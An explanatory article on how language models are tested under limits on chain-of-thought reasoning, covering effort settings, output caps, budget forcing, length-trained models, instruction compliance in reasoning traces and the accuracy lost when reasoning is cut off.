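# Testing Language Models under Limits on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

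## What does it mean to test a model with limited reasoning?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has already written influences the next token. Many models use this to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a test with limited reasoning, the tester asks ordinary questions but limits the length of this written work, prescribes its form or forbids it, and then counts how many answers are still right.

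Researchers call the written work a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a sum about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Before the question, the model saw a solved example about tennis balls. When the example gave only its result, the model wrongly answered 27. When the example included its steps, the model wrote out steps too and reached the correct answer, 9. Newer models can also do the sum in a separate block before the answer. The first two rows below follow the 2022 example, and the third is an invented counterpart.

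| Way of answering | Separate reasoning block | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | "The answer is 27." |
| Steps in the answer | None | "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." |
| Separate block | "20 of the 23 are gone, so 3 are left. 6 more makes 9. Check: 9 − 6 + 20 = 23." | "9" |

Wei and colleagues found that written steps helped beyond the apple example, as long as the problems were hard enough. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, written steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that need only one step, they helped very little or lowered scores.

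A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually in a separate block. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) cautions that "reasoning" here means only that the model outputs an intermediate trace, not that it thinks like a human. Users, including outside testers, often cannot read this trace, though they can often count its tokens. OpenAI leaves the reasoning tokens out of the response but bills them as output, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record with an optional summary.

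Most providers now offer an effort setting, which changes how much a model reasons without fixing a number of tokens. OpenAI's values run from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them. Anthropic describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" in its developer documentation (*Effort*). Anthropic's setting also affects the whole response, including explanations and calls to outside tools, so a score at low effort can reflect fewer tool calls as well as less reasoning.

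Language models were writing out their reasoning slightly before the practice was called chain of thought. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes how Nye and colleagues used intermediate computations, which they called scratchpads, to improve models' work on programs. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues got similar behaviour from large models by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no extra training. OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe. Developers then added settings for how much a model reasons. According to Microsoft's programming reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 had no "none" setting, while GPT-5.1 uses "none" by default. By July 2026, Raschka notes, each size of GPT-5.6 had roughly five or six settings,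 and Anthropic offers an effort menu to users of its Claude app.

### Who runs these tests

Developers test models with limited reasoning mostly to save money. OpenAI estimates that its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem, so a cheaper setting that gives equally good answers is worth finding. Anthropic advises developers to run an "effort sweep" on their own tests when they change models, because the same effort setting can produce a different amount of thinking on the new model.

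Safety institutes have nearly the opposite worry, that a test with little inference compute (the computation a model uses while working on a task) will miss something the model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) want scores across a wide range of inference compute. Scores at the high end help show what well-resourced actors could achieve, and scores at the low end help show how people with less money could misuse a model.

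Other researchers limit reasoning to learn whether the written steps contribute to the model's answer. They remove the steps or replace them with something else.

### Non-thinking mode and direct answers

Many reasoning models have a non-thinking mode, which skips the separate reasoning block. The model can still write the same steps in its answer, as in the second row of the table, so on many tasks it is wrong to report a score from this mode as performance "without reasoning".

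In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) began the response of a version of DeepSeek-R1 with a fabricated thinking block, which held only a one-sentence statement that the thinking was finished. The model then wrote out a solution in steps. This "NoThinking" condition used between 2.0 and 5.1 times fewer tokens than the normal mode, but the model still reasoned in its answer. In *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), the prompt template for the same condition even includes an instruction to reason step by step.

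*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by separating the final answer in each response from the readable text around it. It counts responses with no such text as direct answers in the strict sense. For the rest, a second model classified whether the text contained at least one inferential step, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five human annotators agreed with these yes-or-no classifications 98.8% of the time on average. The length of the text is a poor indicator of whether it contains reasoning. For example, if a model is asked for 42 + 79, the response "Let me think about this carefully. The answer is 121" contains no inferential step, while the shorter "110 + 11 = 121" does.

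With thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions, which in this study were maths problems. Across all the models, the rate was 99.69% on open-ended questions, 45.57% on multiple choice and 5.15% on yes-or-no questions. Those are different benchmarks, so the subject matter could explain part of the gap. To check, Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of numerical questions in all three formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B, again with thinking off. The format still made a large difference. The model answered directly 62.5% of the time when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed value, 10.5% of the time when it had multiple-choice options, and never when it had to produce the value itself.

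A firmer instruction only partly stops models from reasoning in their responses. When Lei and colleagues told the models to give the final answer directly without any reasoning, the share of direct answers on open-ended questions rose from near zero to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. They then forced four of the models to continue from the words "The answer is" and an opened answer box. Mean accuracy on open-ended questions was 83.78% in plain non-thinking mode and 32.76% with the forced opening. Two testers could therefore both describe their condition as "no reasoning" and publish results 51 points apart for the same models and questions. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since the models sometimes left the box empty or unclosed, and corrections after the first box received no credit.

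Earlier work had also found that reasoning models do not always follow an instruction to skip their thinking. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites Zhu and colleagues for this finding, and *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) bases a training method on it.

Even when a model answers directly, without writing any reasoning first, this rules out only written reasoning, because the model still computes something between the question and the first token of its answer. Lei and colleagues deliberately make no claim about that hidden computation.

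Testers cannot fully turn off thinking on some current models. Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error when a request disables thinking, and GPT-6 Astra returns one when a request sets effort to "none". According to *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of Google's guide, developers cannot turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro, and the "minimal" setting on Gemini 3 Flash makes thinking unlikely but still possible. The lowest available effort is the nearest substitute, but it does not always prevent thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude at low effort skips thinking on simple tasks but still does some on others, so a single low-effort score can mix responses with and without thinking.

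### Limits on length, form and presence

A length limit restricts how many tokens the model uses. FutureSearch, a company that tests these settings, sorts the providers' controls into effort levels and caps on thinking tokens. It matters a lot which tokens a cap counts. A reasoning budget covers only the reasoning, whereas an output cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, and OpenAI warns that a response can hit an output cap before any visible text appears. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens for each call to a model and, separately, 5 to 30 million tokens for a whole attempt at a task in their main experiment. Describing that test as "capped at 16,000 tokens" would omit which tokens were counted and the separate limit on the whole attempt.

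Limits on form allow the model to reason but restrict how it writes that reasoning. The tester may require a particular language, a fixed template or a restricted set of words. Wei and colleagues tried an early version in which the model could write only an equation before its answer. This helped little on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the word problem into an equation, but it raised scores on problems of one or two steps.

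A limit on presence determines whether the model writes any reasoning before its answer. The order matters because steps written after the answer cannot have influenced it. When Wei and colleagues asked for the chain of thought after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought.

These categories overlap. A rule that permits only equations also shortens the reasoning, and a cap of ten tokens nearly forbids it. The categories can also be separated. In another variant, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which used tokens without expressing any steps, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Measuring the effect of a form of reasoning therefore requires taking length into account as well.

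### Measured accuracy and capability

Every score in this field depends on two things, the model and the protocol. The protocol is everything about the test except the model and the questions: the prompt, the limits, the tools, the number of attempts, any feedback, and the scoring. Measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions can then be written as a function:

A(model, protocol) = questions scored as correct ÷ questions asked

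The effect of a limit is the difference between two such values, for the same model and the same questions, with everything in the protocol except the limit held constant:

effect = A(model, limited) − A(model, unlimited)

If a model scores 90% without the limit and 80% with it, the limit's effect is −10 percentage points. Every run has some ceiling, so in practice "unlimited" means a ceiling so high that responses rarely reach it.

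The results of Ma and colleagues show why the notation should include the protocol. With a budget of 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of competition maths problems, their NoThinking condition scored 51.3% and normal thinking scored 28.9%. With a budget of around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking generally scored higher on single attempts. So we can't say whether the thinking block helps this model without stating the token budget.

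Capability, by contrast, is what the model could do under some reasonable protocol, or roughly the highest value of A that any such protocol would yield. Setting aside lucky guesses and leaked answers, a single score gives only a lower bound on capability. McFadyen and colleagues liken testing a model with a modest budget and one chance to submit, the usual practice, to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. When they raised the budgets well above the published defaults, scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).

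One objection to this definition is that if a failure can always be blamed on the protocol, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. I think the objection has some force, and McFadyen and colleagues concede part of it by noting that when extra compute brings no improvement, the cause may be a real limit of the model or a set-up that fails to draw the ability out. Testers can respond by stating which protocols they tried and limiting their claim to those. How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who will run a model at low effort wants to know its low-effort score, and what the model could do with more effort matters little for that use.

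When a score falls under a limit, any of the following may be the reason, and several can operate at once:

- The task needs more reasoning than the limit allows.
- The limit cut the response off before the model had stated an answer, even if the reasoning was on course.
- The model did not follow the limit, and the tester marked the overlong or disallowed response as wrong.
- The required format took effort of its own, so that the model made mistakes it would not have made in its usual style.
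- The model gave the right answer, but the scoring program failed to find it.

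## How is a limit on reasoning length imposed, and do models obey it?

Testers have five main ways to limit how long a model reasons, and each can distort a score differently. A model can't write past an output cap, but the cap may cut it off before it has given an answer. If the tester instead asks for brevity in the prompt, the model always gets to finish but may write far more than requested.

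| Method | What the tester fixes | Notice the model gets | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | The wording of the request | The limit, in words | Nothing |
| Output cap | The maximum for reasoning and answer together | None, unless the prompt mentions it | Generation stops, finished or not |
| Budget forcing | A maximum or minimum for the reasoning | None until the inserted text appears | A program ends or extends the reasoning |
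| Effort setting | A level, such as "low" | Depends on the provider | There is no fixed limit to reach |
| Trained length control | A requested number, for a model trained to match it | The number, in the prompt | Nothing from outside; the model has learned to stop near it |

### Requests in the prompt

The simplest method is to state the limit in the prompt, for example "use at most 500 tokens". Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried three kinds of request on a model they had trained to reason. A maximum number of thinking tokens failed because the model couldn't reliably count tokens, even after training to do so. They also set a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, but the model wrote either a few long steps or many short ones, so the total hardly changed. A general request to think for a short or a long time could work, in that the model thought longer when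 asked to.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the gap between requested and actual reasoning length for two open models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Thinking tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
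| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

When asked in the prompt for 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B went over on 82.5% of the problems. When asked for 1,024, it went over on only 15.7% and usually stopped well short. Verma concludes that the request is only advisory, and that asking for more tokens changed neither the length of the reasoning nor the answers. The claim about length seems too strong, since Qwen3-8B used 70% more tokens at the highest request than at the lowest. The comparison also lacks a run with no request, so it is unclear how far 433 tokens is below the model's natural length (what it would use if nothing stopped it).

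Accuracy stayed about the same, and Verma attributes the differences to chance variation between runs. But both models already solve about nine in ten of these problems, so the result may not apply to harder ones.

### Output caps

An output cap is a setting in the software that runs the model. The software counts every generated token and stops generation at the cap, even mid-sentence. The cap is not part of the model's input, so the model reasons at its usual length until the software stops it.

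Every response therefore obeys the cap, but the reasoning can use all the tokens and leave none for the answer. In a separate run, Verma capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens with thinking switched on. The reasoning used all 256, and accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 92.0% when the prompt only asked for 256 thinking tokens. The comparison is rough, since the two runs may differ in other ways.

### Budget forcing

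Budget forcing also limits the reasoning from outside, but it leaves room for an answer. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, and then controlled its length as follows:

1. The model starts to reason, and a program counts its thinking tokens.
2. If the count reaches the maximum, the program inserts the marker that normally ends the thinking, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". The model continues from there and gives the best answer it has so far.
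3. If the model tries to stop before a minimum, the program blocks the end marker and can insert the word "Wait" instead. The model then carries on reasoning.

In one example, the model was asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It counted two and tried to stop. After the program inserted "Wait", the model reread the question and reached the correct answer, three. Inserting "Wait" repeatedly raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Further insertions brought no more improvement and could send the model into loops.

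To compare budget forcing with requests in the prompt, Muennighoff and colleagues defined a measure they call Control:

Control = evaluation runs whose thinking length stayed within the limit ÷ all evaluation runs

Budget forcing scored 100% on Control, requests with a step limit 60%, general requests for short or long thinking 50%, and requests with a token limit 40%. These percentages are imprecise because each method had only five runs, or two for the general request. The 40%, for example, means that two of five runs stayed within the limit. Each run is a pass through the whole benchmark, so Control differs from a compliance rate, which is the share of individual responses that obey. Budget forcing will score 100% with any model because a program ends the thinking at the maximum, so its score doesn't measure whether the model obeys.

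Implementations of budget forcing vary. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes one that cuts the output at 90% of the budget and adds "The final answer is". With a budget of 2,048 tokens, this leaves about 200 tokens for the answer. If the model finishes too soon, this version removes the text after the last line break and adds "Wait..." so that the model continues.

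### Training a model to match a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, object that budget forcing often interrupts a model in the middle of a step. They trained a model to fit its reasoning to a requested length instead. They started from a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that already reasoned about maths. To each training problem they added "Think for n tokens", with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards responses that earn a higher reward, with this formula:

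reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens used|

A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the requested length gets 0. The penalty applies to answers that are too short as well as too long, so the model loses reward when it solves an easy problem in fewer tokens than requested.

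Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats the number as a maximum length. A wrong answer earns a reward of 0. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly at the maximum, up to 1 if it is shorter, and less than 0.5, down to 0, if it is longer. The penalty is gradual because a sudden drop to zero would give the training method little to learn from.

On maths problems, the average length of the first version's responses was within about 3% of the requested length, but responses that were too long offset ones that were too short in this average. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't let them cancel, was 18%. Another 500 steps of training cut it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths. The model followed requested lengths less closely outside maths, with an average error of about 21% on other reasoning tests and 41% on MMLU, a test of general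 knowledge, where it tended to miss long targets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning is mostly unnecessary on MMLU.

These results seem to conflict with the finding in *s1* that a model couldn't count tokens even after training. The difference is probably due to the kind of training. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model to imitate examples, whereas Aggarwal and Welleck rewarded theirs for keeping to the requested length. But the models and the range of lengths also differed, so neither paper establishes the cause.

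With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the model it was trained from did under budget forcing. Interruptions don't explain the whole gap, since L1 had also been trained to solve problems briefly.

A length limit can lead to a wrong answer even when the response fits within it. In one published example, Aggarwal and Welleck gave L1 the same complex-number problem twice. With 512 tokens requested, the model finished its solution without being cut off, but it added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which made its answer wrong. With 3,600 tokens requested, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were also about half as frequent in 512-token responses as in 4,096-token ones. This is consistent with the idea that short reasoning leaves mistakes uncorrected, though a single selected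 example can't establish it.

Unlike the other methods, training changes the model, so both terms in A(model, protocol) are different. L1's score therefore measures what a model can do after practice at short reasoning, not how the original model would perform under the same limit.

### Effort settings

An effort setting lets the tester choose a labeled level but not an exact reasoning length, and some options change more than the amount of reasoning. Raschka notes that the "Ultra" option of GPT-5.6 Sol uses a similar effort level to "Max" but speeds up the work with four subagents, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

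Outsiders know less about how developers train these levels than about what the levels do. Anthropic's description of its setting as a "behavioral signal", for example, doesn't explain how the model learned to respond to it. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers trained a related control into a released reasoning model. They added "Think for maximum N tokens" to training problems, with N set to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. They then trained the model for about 300 steps with L1's exact-length reward to teach it to control how long it reasoned, followed by about 100 steps with the L1-Max reward to teach it to use fewer tokens where it could.

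The same technique could in principle produce named levels, with "low" standing for a small N. We can't infer from this whether OpenAI or Anthropic does anything similar.

### How often models obey

Length is only one of the things a tester may want to control, and open models have followed most instructions about their reasoning badly. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models 300 questions from maths, science and common-sense tests. Each question came with one of six instructions about the reasoning:

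- use only a particular language, such as Chinese
- stay below a given number of words
- finish with an exact disclaimer, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI"
- write in JSON, a structured data format
- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

On average, the models obeyed the instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to reasoning in the visible response. The best model, a large version of Qwen3, obeyed in 25.0% of its reasoning traces, although the paper's abstract puts every model below 25%. Compliance varied greatly with the type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language the prompt asked for, but no model produced its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals.

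Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that 20% of the traces GPT-OSS-120B produced when given no limit already fell below it. A compliance rate of 20% would therefore suggest that GPT-OSS-120B was ignoring the instruction. The other five models usually write longer traces, so they would probably score even lower if they ignored it. Any test of a length limit needs a baseline like this, because some responses may meet the limit even without being asked to.

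Kwon and colleagues tested whether models disobey instructions about their reasoning because they can't tell which part of their output counts as "reasoning". When the prompt named the markers around the reasoning block, compliance didn't change significantly in the three models tested. They suspect that training is the cause instead. As Raschka explains, the reward that taught DeepSeek-R1 to reason depended only on the final answer and the response format, not on what the reasoning contained. Such training does little to encourage reasoning that is short or free of commas.

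Models also seem to obey less when questions are harder. Each model in *ReasonIF* tended to obey more on the question sets where it got more answers right. The average correlation was 0.78 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but it was calculated from only five question sets per model. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to break a rule. After Kwon and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation stayed positive for all six models but fell to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1.

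Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found a similar pattern with a benchmark called MathIF, which adds one to three instructions to each maths problem. The instructions apply to the response, so MathIF doesn't test whether models can control a separate reasoning block. The best of 23 models followed all the instructions on 50.71% of the problems. Compliance was highest on the easiest problems and fell as the reasoning grew longer. Using "Wait" to extend one model's reasoning made it follow fewer instructions, so budget forcing may make a model less likely to keep to a required format.

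Training a model to follow length limits doesn't make it good at following instructions in general. Each of the two L1 models followed all its instructions on 19.76% of the MathIF problems. The model from which Aggarwal and Welleck built them did so on 14.52%, so the length training doesn't appear to have made instruction-following worse.

Models can be made to obey more often, but sometimes they become less accurate. When Kwon and colleagues told models that they had not followed the instruction in their reasoning and let them try again, compliance rose but stayed below 45% for every model. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that followed the instruction, which raised its compliance from 11% to 27% while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Longer training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%.

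All these compliance rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, including the Qwen3 models in Verma's more recent test. Newer models may follow length requests much better or no better, so a tester should measure compliance on the model being tested instead of using a rate from *ReasonIF*.

### The effect of a limit and the effect of obeying it

When some responses exceed a limit, "the effect of the limit" can mean either the effect of being given the limit or the effect of obeying it. The first is measured across all responses, including those that exceed the limit, and is the number a developer needs when planning to request the limit in a product. The second matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can manage with less reasoning.

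Verma's result for Qwen3-8B shows why the effect of requesting a limit should be separated from the effect of keeping to it. When asked to stay within 256 tokens, the model scored 92.0%, so asking for brevity appears to have done no harm. But most responses exceeded the limit, so that score is weak evidence of whether the model can solve these problems within 256 tokens.

It's tempting to estimate the effect of obeying by keeping only the obedient responses. This goes wrong because easy questions need less reasoning, so responses to them are more likely to fit the limit. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and that a request for short reasoning makes no difference at all to which answers are right:

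| Questions | Right without the request | Right with the request | Responses that obey | Right among those that obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 45 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| 50 hard | 25 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| All 100 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 41 |

The request has no effect on accuracy, which is 70% with or without it. Among the responses that complied with the request, however, accuracy is 41 out of 50, or 82%. A tester who kept only these responses would have removed most of the hard questions, and would wrongly report that shorter reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points.

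Comparing the same 50 questions with and without the request would fix the problem in this example, but it isn't always enough. Even on a single question, a model's shorter attempts may be the ones that happened to start well. Muennighoff and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeatedly sampled responses to AIME problems until one was short enough. For a limit of 3,500 thinking tokens, this took an average of 655 tries. Accuracy fell as they loosened the limit, although it should rise if extra reasoning helps. In one case they inspected, the short solution used the right method from the start, while the longer one kept backtracking. They suspect that long responses are often long because the model has made mistakes. If so, selecting short responses also selects attempts that happened to avoid early mistakes.

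A better estimate includes every response and divides the change in accuracy by the share of responses that the request brought under the limit. Suppose 20% of responses fall within the limit without the request and 60% do with it, so the request brought 40% under the limit. If accuracy over all responses falls by 4 points, obeying would lower accuracy on those 40% by about 10 points on average (4 ÷ 0.4).

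This calculation assumes that the request affects accuracy only by bringing responses under the limit. That is doubtful for language models, because the request can shorten a response without bringing it under the limit. Where the assumption looks weak, it is safest to report the request's effect on accuracy over all responses, along with the compliance rate and the actual response lengths.

### What an outside tester cannot see

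Kwon and colleagues left the Claude models and OpenAI's o-series out of *ReasonIF* because, as of October 2025, their programming interfaces didn't provide the reasoning traces. If a service hides the reasoning but reports its token count, a tester can still check whether the model kept to a length limit, but not whether the hidden text was in Chinese, contained commas or repeated the same step ten times. A summary of the reasoning, such as Google offers, doesn't help much with those checks because it is a separate text that may differ in language and format. Outside testers also can't use budget forcing on hidden reasoning, because they can't insert "Wait" or an end marker into it.

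Reasoning length can be hard to measure even for open models. Verma left gpt-oss-20b out of the length comparison because the test software couldn't count its reasoning tokens directly.

Where testers can't switch reasoning off either, they can only compare the model's scores at low and high effort. A small difference between those scores doesn't show that the model doesn't need reasoning, because its low-effort responses may already contain all the reasoning the questions require.

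## What happens when the reasoning is cut off by a token limit?

When a model hits an output cap in the middle of its reasoning, it usually gets the question wrong. Either it hasn't worked out the answer yet, or it has but has no tokens left to state it. Under a tight cap, a reasoning model can therefore score far lower than the same model with its thinking switched off.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Coupling Tax* using Qwen3-8B, an open model with thinking and non-thinking modes. They ran all 1,319 GSM8K test problems in both modes under the same token limits. The 2,048-token figure for non-thinking mode is approximate.

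| Output cap (tokens) | Non-thinking accuracy | Thinking accuracy | Thinking responses that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.8% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |
| 2,048 | about 93% | 93.1% | about 93% |

The "coupling" in the title refers to the reasoning and the answer sharing one token limit. With a 512-token cap, responses in non-thinking mode averaged 152 tokens and nearly all finished, while responses in thinking mode averaged 460 and most hit the cap. With a 2,048-token cap, the two modes performed equally well, but thinking mode used an average of 744 tokens, compared with 153 for non-thinking mode.

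Nie and colleagues' experiment probably compares short reasoning that fits under the cap with long reasoning that doesn't, so it provides little evidence about how the model would do with no reasoning at all. They describe the non-thinking mode as answering directly, but 152 tokens is far more than a single number needs, and Lei and colleagues found that models with thinking switched off almost always write out steps on open-ended maths questions.

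### Harder problems and larger models

The crossover is the token cap at which the model scores the same with and without thinking, and it is higher for harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition-level problems, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% without thinking and 54.8% with thinking at a cap of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it scored slightly higher with thinking, at 71.0% compared with 68.6%.

Above the crossover, thinking can score much higher than non-thinking. Nie and colleagues also tested five non-mathematical tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Non-thinking mode led by 49.9% to 16.6% at 256 tokens, but thinking led by 86.0% to 75.1% at 2,048. The largest reversal was on a task that involves tracking objects through a series of swaps, where thinking went from 0.8% at 256 tokens to 99.2% at 2,048, while non-thinking went from 88.8% to 94.8%.

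Small gaps in these results are weak evidence. In a separate run, the thinking mode scored 65.2% on GSM8K at 512 tokens instead of 56.9%, even though the model always picked its most likely next token, which should make runs repeatable. Nie and colleagues attribute such variation to tiny rounding differences between kinds of hardware and advise allowing for 5 to 10 points between runs. Thinking's 2.4-point lead on MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens is smaller than that, so it is uncertain where that crossover occurs.

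They also conclude that the loss grows with model size. Their own figures for GSM8K at 512 tokens point to a different cause:

| Model | Non-thinking | Thinking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems only) | 98.3% | 60.0% | 38.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% | 77.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 77.1 points |

Quadrupling model size within the Qwen3 generation barely changed the gap, and tripling it within Qwen3.5 made no difference either. The gap doubled from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, probably because the newer models reason for longer. The median response of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K was 993 tokens long, compared with 540 for Qwen3-8B. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% without. A token limit that is high enough for one model may therefore be far too low for its successor.

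### A formula for the loss

Every response under a cap either finishes or gets cut off, so accuracy in thinking mode is a weighted average of two groups:

accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × t

Here F is the share of responses that finish, a is the accuracy of those responses, and t is the accuracy of those the cap cuts off. Out of N questions, the model finishes F × N and gets a share a of those right. It fails to finish the other (1 − F) × N and gets a share t of those right. Adding the correct answers from both groups and dividing by N gives the formula.

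For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with 512 tokens, F was 0.374, a was 99.0% and t was 31.8%:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

The model finished about 493 problems and got 488 of them right. It also got about 263 of the 826 unfinished problems right. The formula's result necessarily matches the measured score exactly, because all three inputs come from the same run. Breaking the score down this way shows that almost every wrong answer came from a response that ran out of tokens.

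The easiest problems need the least reasoning, so the model finishes them first. The 99.0% therefore doesn't prove that the model would get nearly everything right if it were always allowed to finish.

The same formula gives the crossover. If n is the accuracy of the non-thinking mode, the modes tie when

F × a + (1 − F) × t = n

Solving for F gives

F = (n − t) ÷ (a − t) = (93.1 − 31.8) ÷ (99.0 − 31.8) = 61.3 ÷ 67.2 ≈ 0.91

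Thinking mode would therefore match non-thinking mode only when about 91% of its responses could finish within the token limit. The crossover is far above the typical response length because many of the long responses must also finish, and a limit of 540 tokens would let only half of all responses do so. The two modes did match at 2,048 tokens, where about 93% of responses finished.

The calculation treats a and t as fixed, and both change with the cap:

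| Test and cap | F | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 256 tokens | 1.4% | 100% | 16.8% |
| GSM8K, 512 tokens | 37.4% | 99.0% | 31.8% |
| MATH-500, 1,024 tokens | 0.2% | 100% | 17.8% |
| MATH-500, 2,048 tokens | 17.8% | 78.7% | 36.5% |

A higher cap lets the model finish harder problems, which it gets wrong more often, so a falls. The responses that are still cut off have got further by the time they stop, and more of them already contain the right answer, so t rises even though the problems left in that group are harder on average.

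This limits how far the formula can predict. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Nie and colleagues used the values of a and t from 512 tokens to estimate accuracy at 2,048, and came within 0.8 points. On MATH-500, the same method was off by about 12 points when it used values from 1,024 tokens to estimate accuracy at 2,048. Both estimates also require F at the new cap, so a tester has to know how long the responses would run.

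### Lost answers and unfinished reasoning

A token limit can cut off a response before the model has solved the problem, or after it has solved it but before it states a final answer, and these failures call for different remedies. Suppose a shop has 14 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 9 pencils, and the model must work out how many are left. If the response is cut off after "14 × 12 = 168", the reasoning is unfinished, whereas if it is cut off after "14 × 12 = 168, and 168 − 9 = 159. Let me check", the model has solved the problem and only the final statement of the answer is missing.

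The scoring rule affects which of these count as failures, so t depends on the scoring program as well as on the model. When Nie and colleagues found no marked answer in a response, their program took the last number in the text. It would mark the first fragment correct because its last number is 159, and the second wrong because its last number is 168. It would also mark the first wrong if the model had got as far as "Check: 159 + 9 = 168".

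Nie and colleagues report that without such rules, thinking accuracy at 512 tokens drops below 6%. They take this as a sign that cut-off responses rarely contain a readable answer and that their scoring favors the thinking mode. I doubt the second claim. Finished responses alone contributed 37 points, so truncation can't explain a score below 6%. The stricter rule seems to have required an explicit "Final answer" marker, which appeared in 6.1% of the thinking responses and only 0.6% of the non-thinking responses at 256 tokens. The same rule would therefore have reduced the non-thinking score to almost zero too.

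A more direct way to tell lost answers from unfinished reasoning is to guarantee the model some room for its answer and see whether accuracy recovers. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues tried two versions of this with Qwen3-8B:

| Condition | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, 512 tokens in total | 56.0% | 460 |
| Thinking, with the last 256 of 512 tokens reserved for the answer | 56.0% | 460 |
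| 256 tokens of thinking, then a separate non-thinking step of up to 256 | 67.6% | 263 |
| Non-thinking, 256 tokens | 87.0% | 147 |

Reserving tokens for the answer made no difference, and the paper concludes that 256 tokens of reasoning were too few, not that the cap had hurt the model by cutting off its answer. But the two 512-token rows, with and without the reserve, have the same accuracy and average length, and in both of them 62.6% of responses hit the cap. Since 98.6% of the model's responses run past 256 tokens, a working reserve would have interrupted nearly all of them and changed these numbers, so the reserve may never have taken effect.

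On MATH-500, adding a separate answering step more than tripled the score. The test used 106 hard problems that Qwen3-8B had failed to finish within 512 tokens in non-thinking mode. In thinking mode with 1,024 tokens, it finished none of them, and scoring its unfinished reasoning directly gave 10.4%. When the model was given that reasoning in non-thinking mode, with up to 256 more tokens to answer, it scored 35.8%.

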